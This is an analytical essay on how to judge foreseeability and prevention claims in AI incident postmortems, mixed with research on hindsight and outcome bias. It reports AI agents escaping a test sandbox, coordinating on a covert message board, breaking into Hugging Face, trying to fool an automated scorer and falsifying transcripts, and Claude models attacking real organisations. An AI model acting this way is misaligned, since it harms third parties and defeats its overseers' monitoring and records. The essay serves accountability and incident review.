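# Judging foreseeability and prevention claims in AI incident postmortems

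## What an AI incident postmortem claims and how its claims can be wrong

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system caused harm or unauthorised access. A postmortem is a written analysis meant to explain an incident and prevent a repeat. Companies often write postmortems about their own systems, and outsiders rely on these accounts to decide what went wrong, who should be held responsible and what should change.

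In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published postmortems of cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A month earlier, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its released models "would have blocked the behaviors identified".

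OpenAI's remark is a foreseeability claim, which concerns what people could have gathered before the harm from the information they had. Anthropic's is a prevention claim, which says that a named safeguard stopped, or would have stopped, a particular harm. Both rest on an account of what happened, which takes up most of a typical postmortem. A writer can describe the events accurately and still be wrong about whether anyone should have foreseen the harm or what would have prevented it.

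### The two main cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some of the usual safeguards off so that it would measure the models' full ability. From July 8, agents (models that act on their own through software tools) got around the isolation and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took a smaller part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they worked together through an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent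 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the board at roughly 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it with its test four days later.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents. A later search found a fourth, from January 2026. The four incidents involved seven runs and four versions of its Claude models. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment gave them access, and they attacked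 real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

Both cases arose in testing, which affects who counts them as incidents. The OECD's public incident monitor has an entry on the Hugging Face intrusion, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The entry, written by an AI system, treats the malfunction during testing as the cause of real disruption. Legal definitions are often narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the European Union's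 AI Act requires serious, actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses. The Act's reporting duties for makers of the most capable models begin only when a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never released to the market.

Failures in released products raise the same questions about events, foresight and prevention. But safeguards are normally running when a product fails, so a postmortem has to explain why they did not work, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic documents mostly speculate about whether missing safeguards would have worked. The evidence is also more scattered, across users, partner companies and cloud providers. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

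### What evidence each claim needs

An account of what happened needs records made at the time, such as logs of commands and network traffic, transcripts of what the models wrote and did, alerts, and staff messages. Records from two parties who worked separately are much more convincing than records from one. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. The match was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same event.

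Accounts of an incident can change even when they are based on good records. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) described agents that broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also changed its view of the incident, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies (ones at odds with what their developers intended) to solve hard tasks.

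Claims about a model's motives are the weakest part of any such postmortem. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. It based this mainly on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic withdrew the claim and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The company had the transcripts of those three incidents all along, but had put too much weight on the models' own explanations of their conduct.

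The records behind a postmortem are sometimes suspect. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements may be true if they concern different records or different attempts, but anyone who builds a timeline from those transcripts needs to know which is the case. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

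Foreseeability claims need a different kind of evidence. An event was foreseeable if it was likely enough, given the information available at the time, that a competent person in that role should have acted on it. To judge this, a reader must know who saw which signs, how they interpreted them, and what else they were dealing with that day. Even a perfect log of the agents' actions would not include this information. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. This is a serious gap for a foreseeability claim because OpenAI lists warning signs going back to May, and a reader cannot tell how they looked to the people who saw them.

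The wording of a foreseeability claim also affects how much it admits. The technical report says early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post from the same day, says they "should" have. "Could" is a very small admission, because almost any warning could have led somebody to act sooner, while "should" implies that the company failed to meet a standard.

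Prevention claims are even harder to judge, because they concern events that never took place. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter, a monitor, an isolated test environment or a human check. The claim that a safeguard would have stopped an incident is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Even the claim that a safeguard did stop a harm implies a counterfactual, that the harm would otherwise have followed. No log can settle a counterfactual, so the evidence has to come from a test, such as running the safeguard over the records of the incident, or from an argument about how the safeguard works and what the agents would have done next.

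In a section heading of its report, OpenAI claimed that its production guardrails "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. Evidence for that claim would not show that the guardrails would have prevented harm, because detection prevents harm only if a person or an automatic control acts on it. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. Staff investigated, and the run continued.

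A foreseeability claim easily turns into a prevention claim when another writer repeats it. OpenAI's sentence was about responding earlier, but The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), was about stopping the breach. The headline assumes that an earlier response would have been good enough, and there is some reason to doubt that. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI responded to a related compromise by taking the affected server offline, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the weaknesses it knew of. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way to the internet. An earlier response of the same kind might have delayed the breach by only a few days, whereas stopping cybersecurity evaluations until someone understood the message board could well have prevented it. OpenAI did not specify in its sentence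 which kind of response it meant.

### The blameless postmortem

The word "postmortem" comes from medicine, where a post-mortem examination establishes why a patient died. Software engineers adopted it for the reviews they hold after an outage, which include a timeline, an analysis of causes and a list of repairs. In 2012 John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote an influential essay on "blameless" postmortems that drew on safety thinking from fields such as aviation and health care, and in 2016 engineers at Google gave the practice a chapter in their book *Site Reliability Engineering*. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why a step that turned out badly looked right at the time. Engineers can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. This is mostly a practical measure, since people who expect punishment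 leave things out, and the same problem can then cause another outage.

Blamelessness is a way of getting at the facts, not a finding that nobody was at fault. An engineering team that wants to repair its own service loses little by leaving fault aside. When one company's agents break into another's systems, the second company may want to know whether someone was careless, and so may a regulator. Anthropic's July post invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and explained that Anthropic was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although its evaluation partner had built the misconfigured environment. That approach is generous to the partner and probably useful for repairs, but it leaves open how responsibility was actually divided between the two.

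### What a wrong answer costs

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. That advice looks bad given what agents did two weeks later, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported for the news site Axios that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". But the decision may have been reasonable at the time. ExploitGym exists to make models attack software, so some alarming traffic from it was to be expected, and OpenAI has published too little about what the staff knew for an outsider to judge. If the decision was reasonable, blaming the staff for it would be unjust and would teach whoever is on call next to write less down.

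A company that misdiagnoses an incident spends money and effort on the wrong fix. Anthropic's July post described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools and task. If that were right, the fix would be to seal the test environments and monitor them better. By the end of August, Anthropic no longer believed that the incidents were operational issues alone (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and its September assessment described models that explained away evidence and took harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But isolation would not have helped in a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took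 unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Errors about prevention can also lead people to trust a safeguard more than they should. When Anthropic later tested several safeguards on the records of its incidents, most did well, but one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that test, the company could easily have counted those monitors as protection against this kind of incident.

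Reading a postmortem too charitably can mean mistaking real negligence for bad luck. OpenAI attributed its models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A month later, the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced the opening of a New York Times investigation. According to the Times, two employees had told top executives months before the incident that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives had answered that the tests needed to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. If that is accurate, the thin monitoring was at least partly a choice that managers made after a warning, however ingenious the agents were.

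In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object for this reason to calling the agents "rogue". A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect managers' decisions may end up helping the company defend itself.

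## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement, and what reduces the distortion

Anyone who reads today that OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27 also knows that agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Knowing this can make the break-in look more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. It can also make the staff's decision look worse than it was, through outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision worse when it turned out badly.

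The two biases often occur together but are separate mistakes. A reviewer might accept that the break-in looked like a one-in-a-hundred risk on June 27 and still think less of the staff because it happened. Another might exaggerate how clear the warning signs were without blaming anyone for missing them.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Historians complained about hindsight long before psychologists measured it. In her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter observed that a warning signal looks "crystal clear" after a disaster but is obscure and ambiguous beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff later tested the effect of hindsight in an experiment, and in *Judgment and Decision Making* he names her book as a strong influence.

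For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, together with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence at the end, which presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. For three of these groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been in the light of the passage. With 20 students in each group, the average estimates for the Gurkha war were:

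| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six trials of this kind on four events, with about 370 students, which allowed 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Hardly anyone called an outcome certain. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and the multiplier was larger for outcomes that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. This is a problem for postmortems, which often cover incidents that few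 people expected.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Fischhoff asked the students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on average. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, close to the 4.28 from students who had read no outcome. Similarly, OpenAI drew up its list of warning signs after the break-in, and each item looks relevant partly because the reader knows what followed.

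This need not be an error, because a person who learns how a war ended has learned something about the war and may be right to revise an estimate. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore gave 80 students the passages with outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known. The drop from the earlier 10.8 points was not statistically significant.

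In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to reading a postmortem, because the reader has to work out how a situation looked to somebody else. The students seemed to base their guesses on what they themselves would have thought without knowing the outcome, which they also misjudged.

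### How well the finding has held up

Later researchers have mostly found the bias again, though it is smaller on average than its reputation suggests. In 1991 Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing the outcome and people's judgements. Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

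Direct repeats of Fischhoff's experiment have given mixed results. The replication register run by FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, lists three attempts under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. They had published their plan before collecting data, and the pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12. The register also lists a failed repeat by Pinto (2024), but it may well use the same data as Seda and colleagues. Both titles mention depressive symptoms, and the sentence the register quotes from Pinto is almost identical to one in Seda and colleagues' abstract.

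The failure in Brazil is a good reason not to assume that the bias is 10.8 points everywhere, but it is only weak evidence that the bias doesn't exist, given the two meta-analyses and the larger replication. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment in which people judged the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect there as d = 0.40 in 608 people. Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of judicial decision making, lists several controlled experiments that found it in jurors and professional judges.

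### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists now measure three components of hindsight bias separately, one of which is distorted memory. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not happened. An engineer who tells an investigator in September "I had a bad feeling about that run in June" may likewise be sincere but misremember how worried they were.

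Another component is inevitability, the sense that things were bound to turn out as they did, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". The remaining component is foreseeability, the sense that someone could have known the outcome in advance.

An outcome can be inevitable without being foreseeable. An investigator might conclude that agents were bound to escape from a sandbox with a particular flaw, and also that nobody could have known about the flaw. A postmortem that moves from "this configuration made the escape certain" to "the team should have seen it coming" needs evidence that the team could have known about the flaw.

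Courts can face the same problem. In 2012 an Italian court convicted a group of scientists and a former official of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake at L'Aquila that killed about 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) uses the case to illustrate the bias, arguing that the trial court credited the group with more knowledge than they had. The case is an imperfect example because part of the complaint was that the group had reassured residents, and one can fault people for false reassurance without thinking that they could have predicted an earthquake.

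### Why people cannot simply subtract what they know

Fischhoff thought the most likely explanation was that people combine the outcome with everything else they know about a case. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won reinterprets details such as the mountains and the inexperienced British officers, so that the whole passage seems to lead to a Gurkha victory. This happens without effort, so people do not notice it and do not know what to undo. That would explain why telling students to ignore the outcome had so little effect.

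He also considered that people may reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the points where events could have gone another way, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. Or they may start from a probability of 100%, because the event happened, and not lower it enough. Vanity may also contribute, because people like to think they would have known.

Part of the effect may come from how people understand the task. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, argue that people in conversation usually mention a fact because they want the listener to use it, so a participant who is told the outcome might reasonably take it into account. Their participants gave three estimates in a row for each story. When the instructions switched from judging with the outcome to judging as if in advance, the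 estimates went down again. So people may not entirely lose their earlier state of mind, at least when the stories are short and the request is clear.

### Outcome bias

In the standard experiments on outcome bias, participants know the risks of a decision, so the result should not change how they rate it. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 cases of medical decisions to rate. In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Each student rated a version in which the operation succeeds and one in which it fails, along with versions in which the patient makes the decision.

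The twenty students rated the decisions higher when they turned out well, but that is a very small sample. The effect was d = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.99) for the physician's version of the bypass case, and the interval for the patient's version included zero. The design probably weakened the effect, because some students remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it.

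Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They published their plan in advance and showed each person only one ending, just as people usually see only one outcome of a real decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (d = 1.10). When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are large for psychology and much larger than is typical for hindsight bias, but they come from a single story. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, also includes the physician's version, with averages of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. A later round of the survey gave similar figures.

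Most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment thought that one should take the outcome into account when judging the decision. Their average answers to this question were above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 said that one probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the successful decision 1.71 and the failed one 0.96. Many people seem to believe that results are a fair measure of a decision, and the few who reject this in principle seem mostly to fail to follow their own rule.

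Knowing the outcome also affected professionals' judgements in a study of anaesthetists. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Without knowing the purpose of the study, 112 practising anaesthetists judged whether the care had been appropriate. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, while the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

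This is probably the most relevant of these experiments for readers of incident reports, because the reviewers were experts judging written cases from their own field. Every case ended badly, and the reviewers' verdicts still varied with the severity of the harm. In an AI incident, the same oversight could expose a few hundred rows of data or a hospital's records, and reviewers will be tempted to call it negligent only in the second case.

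Judgements of negligence are open to both biases, because they depend on how likely the harm was and whether someone should have acted on that risk. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flood damage, and about three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants saw the same information after a flood had occurred. A majority of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution that most of the first group had rejected, and they also rated the flood as more likely.

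### When the outcome is real evidence

Judging by results can be rational. If one company's test environments leak three times in a year and its competitors' never do, an outsider who knows nothing else should think worse of that company's engineers. Fischhoff accepted the general point in 1975. He imagined a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the one in the passage. The Gurkhas won two of them, so the judge would put their chance of victory at 50%. If they then win a fifth war, they have won three of five, and the judge can fairly raise the estimate for the next such war to 60%.

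Fischhoff also found an average rise of about ten points in his first experiment, so the size of that shift cannot show that the students were irrational. The evidence for a bias comes from the other two experiments. A judge who is asked what they would have said before the fifth war should still answer 50%, however much they have learned from it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that the bias arises when people do not realise how far an event has changed their view of the world.

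Some evidence suggests that hindsight bias is a side effect of useful learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) studied how people remember their own earlier estimates of quantities. People's memories shifted even when they had learned the true values only for other items of the same kind, and the people who showed the bias also got better at estimating new items. Reading many postmortems may likewise make someone better at judging the next sandbox but worse at judging how the last one looked to the people running it.

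With outcome bias, the amount of updating that is justified depends on what else the reviewer knows. Suppose a reviewer has to judge an on-call team that received an alert and let a test continue. The numbers here are invented. One team in five is careless. After an alert of this kind, a serious breach follows in 6% of cases if the team was careless and in 2% if it was careful. Then a breach happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the team was careless is now

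(0.20 × 0.06) / (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.012 / 0.028 ≈ 43%.

So the reviewer should raise the probability that the team was careless from 20% to 43%, but should still think the team was more likely careful than not. Companies seldom write postmortems when no breach happens. If they did, the probability would fall only from 20% to about 19%, because a night without a breach is almost no evidence that the staff were doing their job well.

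Now suppose the reviewer first reads the team's notes and messages from that day, and these show a thorough investigation, which lowers the chance that the team was careless to 5%. The same breach then raises it to only about 14%. If the records showed everything the team knew and considered, the breach would add nothing, because the reviewer could judge the decision directly. The bypass case is close to this, because the physician knew that 8% of patients die, and the reader learns nothing more about the decision from a death.

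Bias is harder to prove in the anaesthetists' ratings. A written case is never complete, and a permanent injury might suggest that the description left out a mistake, so some drop in the ratings could be reasonable. A drop of 31 points between otherwise identical descriptions seems too large to explain this way, but nobody can say exactly how much of it was bias.

Outsiders therefore have more excuse for judging by results when a company publishes little. Readers of OpenAI's report have little other information about June 27. If a company thinks this is unfair, it can publish its staff's reasoning.

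### Warnings and instructions

Telling people to disregard the outcome is the easiest remedy, but it mostly fails. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift from 10.8 points to 9.2. Kamin and Rachlinski explicitly warned another group in the flood experiment about hindsight, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the participants who had no warning. Salmen and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but their participants had to produce a fresh estimate under new instructions, which demands more than reading a caution. The phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which OpenAI used in its technical report, therefore does little to protect readers from the distortion. It may even do harm if the writer and the reader both take it as proof that someone has already corrected for hindsight.

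Reminding people what the decision maker was trying to do might work better against outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which people relied less on the outcome when experimenters drew attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating. Comparing outcomes may also help. Baron and Hershey's students, who saw the same decision with both endings, showed smaller effects than people who saw only one, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the comparison. A reviewer can make a similar comparison by writing down what the verdict on June 27 would be if the run had ended without incident, and then explaining any difference.

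### Arguing for other outcomes

Making people argue for outcomes that did not occur works better than warning them about hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Others did the same after writing down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Fewer of the people who gave reasons showed the bias, but some still did.

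This is probably because thinking of reasons for the other diagnoses reminds people of facts they had stopped considering once they knew the answer. Incident reviewers could ask, for each warning sign, what harmless explanation a competent person might have had in mind. An alert during ExploitGym has several possible harmless explanations.

Asking people to think of many alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked some people for two ways an event could have turned out differently and others for ten. Those asked for ten ended up more biased. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been hard to avoid. A review template that requires a long list of alternatives could therefore increase the bias it is meant to reduce.

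### Withholding the outcome and keeping records

Withholding the outcome from reviewers is the only way to fully prevent it from distorting their judgement. Blinded review is based on this idea, but it is difficult to apply to famous incidents because everyone who might review them has already heard about them.

A less obvious problem is that the description of a case can reveal its outcome. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, looked for such leaks in tests of medical AI systems. These tests often use cases built from discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know the diagnosis. Using records of 27,489 emergency admissions, Zhu and colleagues checked several places where hindsight could enter and found the largest effect in the text of the case. Removing the names of the diagnoses did not change that effect. The records did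 not include bedside notes from the patient's arrival, so the researchers could not tell how much of the effect was due to hindsight, and they treat their figure as an upper limit.

Similarly, someone who writes a postmortem timeline after a break-in picks the events that led to it and leaves out the rest. Removing the outcome from the timeline does not undo that selection, and an intelligent reader could often guess the outcome from the events included.

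This is a strong argument for using records that people made before they knew the outcome. The participants in the Nixon study misremembered their predictions, but Fischhoff and Beyth could measure the error because they had the original answers. A risk estimate that a team writes down before a test likewise preserves what the team believed at the time. Such a record solves the problem of distorted memory, but it helps less with judgements of inevitability and foreseeability, because someone still has to interpret it. A note saying "some unusual network traffic, probably the test" can look like a careful judgement or a shocking dismissal, depending on what the reader knows about the following fortnight. A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase, so "about 2% likely to be a real escape" is much more useful to a later reviewer than "low risk".

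### Language models as judges

AI systems already do some of this work, as with the OECD's entry on the Hugging Face intrusion, and investigators with tens of thousands of messages to read have good reason to let a model sort them. Models learned from human writing, so they may share human biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some models. Those models are now old, and newer results are less simple.

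The closest test to Fischhoff's is in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang published the plan in advance and used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model estimated the probability of an outcome without being given the actual result. In separate runs, Jhang told the model the outcome and asked it to reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone, sometimes explicitly telling it to ignore the outcome.

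With that instruction, the models showed no hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings all gave slightly lower probabilities after learning the outcome than before. Jhang could not establish why. The models may have overcorrected, or they may have known the items, since the dataset is public. The instruction lowered the estimates in at least two cases. Without it, estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. Both differences are below the five points that Jhang had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

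On this evidence, current models ignore an outcome when instructed to at least as well as Fischhoff's students did. But the evidence comes from everyday situations described in a sentence or two, and it may not apply to a months-long incident with many warning signs. A model that overcorrects is also biased, and its bias would make real negligence look like bad luck.

The problem is harder when the model learned the outcome in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions concerned events from before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read the answers. The researchers told the models to use only information from before January 2023. This instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between questions about those earlier events and questions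 about events after the models' training.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although the two did about equally well on events after both models' training data ended. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contained so much about elections and wars. The Hugging Face break-in was also heavily reported, so a future model would have difficulty disregarding it.

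The model's chain of thought does not reveal the problem. In Li and colleagues' checks, about 99% of the reasoning by models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events. Yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067. If a model argues that an incident was foreseeable and cites only documents from June, an investigator cannot tell from the argument whether the model also used what it knew about July.

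Jhang's results and those of Li and colleagues are compatible. Jhang measured whether the average estimate moved towards the reported outcome, while Li and colleagues measured whether the forecasts were more accurate than they should have been. The studies also used different models and questions. A fact in the prompt is probably easier to set aside than one a model learned from thousands of articles, but nobody has compared the two on the same cases.

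Hindsight can also improve a model's judgement, if the question is about what an action contributed. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had a judge model rank the steps an agent had taken towards a goal, then showed it more and more of what came next. Once the judge had seen everything, steps had moved by an average of 3.30 places. In one example, the agent had to heat a mug. The judge first gave opening the microwave a low score, then raised it to 0.76 after seeing the rest of the run. This is an improvement for tracing causes, because the step was necessary, but the same shift would be hindsight bias if the judge were deciding whether someone acted sensibly at the time. An investigator who uses one model for both tasks has to keep the two questions separate.

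Showing a judge only the result does not solve the problem. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in 400 simulated runs of a customer support agent and asked a mid-sized model to find them from the customer's request and the final reply. When a fault had not spoiled the outcome, the model flagged 45% of the faulty runs, only about five percentage points more than for the fault-free versions of the same runs. A judge of this kind would be nearly useless for finding near misses, where the process was faulty but the outcome looks fine.

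Seeing another reviewer's verdict can bias a model's judgement much as knowing the outcome does. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that models give different scores when they can see an earlier score for the same work. The researchers tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning in one case, and neither reduced the effect. An investigator who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

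It is much easier to withhold an outcome from a model than from a person. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes telling a model to ignore a fact from withholding the fact. A human reviewer who has heard how an incident ended cannot unlearn it, but an investigator can start a new session with the same model and give it only the records from before the incident. If its risk estimate is much lower than the one it gave with the outcome included, the difference is a rough measure of how much the outcome affected the estimate. This works only for incidents that happened after the model's training data ended, and only if the records do not reveal the outcome.

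## Rebuilding what was known before the incident

To judge the advice that OpenAI's on-call staff gave on June 27, an investigator has to find out what information those staff had that day. The best tool is a dated evidence record, a table that lists everything relevant to the risk before the incident and the date each item reached particular people. Some cells usually stay empty, and these gaps show which verdicts have no evidence to support them.

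### What goes into the record

For each item, the investigator notes when it existed, who saw it, what else those people were dealing with, and what they did. Each answer needs a source, preferably one created at the time.

Each item needs two dates, when it was created and when someone first noticed it, because a log entry can sit unread for months. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first file that an agent left on an internal server to April 20. The server supplied agents with software packages, and they later used it as a message board. OpenAI does not say when anyone noticed the file. A reader could conclude that the company had almost twelve weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face, when it may have had none from this item.

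A postmortem should name the person or team that saw each item, and never attribute the knowledge to a whole company. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed this. Other teams don't learn what one team knows unless somebody tells them, and in a large company the failure to tell them may be the main thing to explain.

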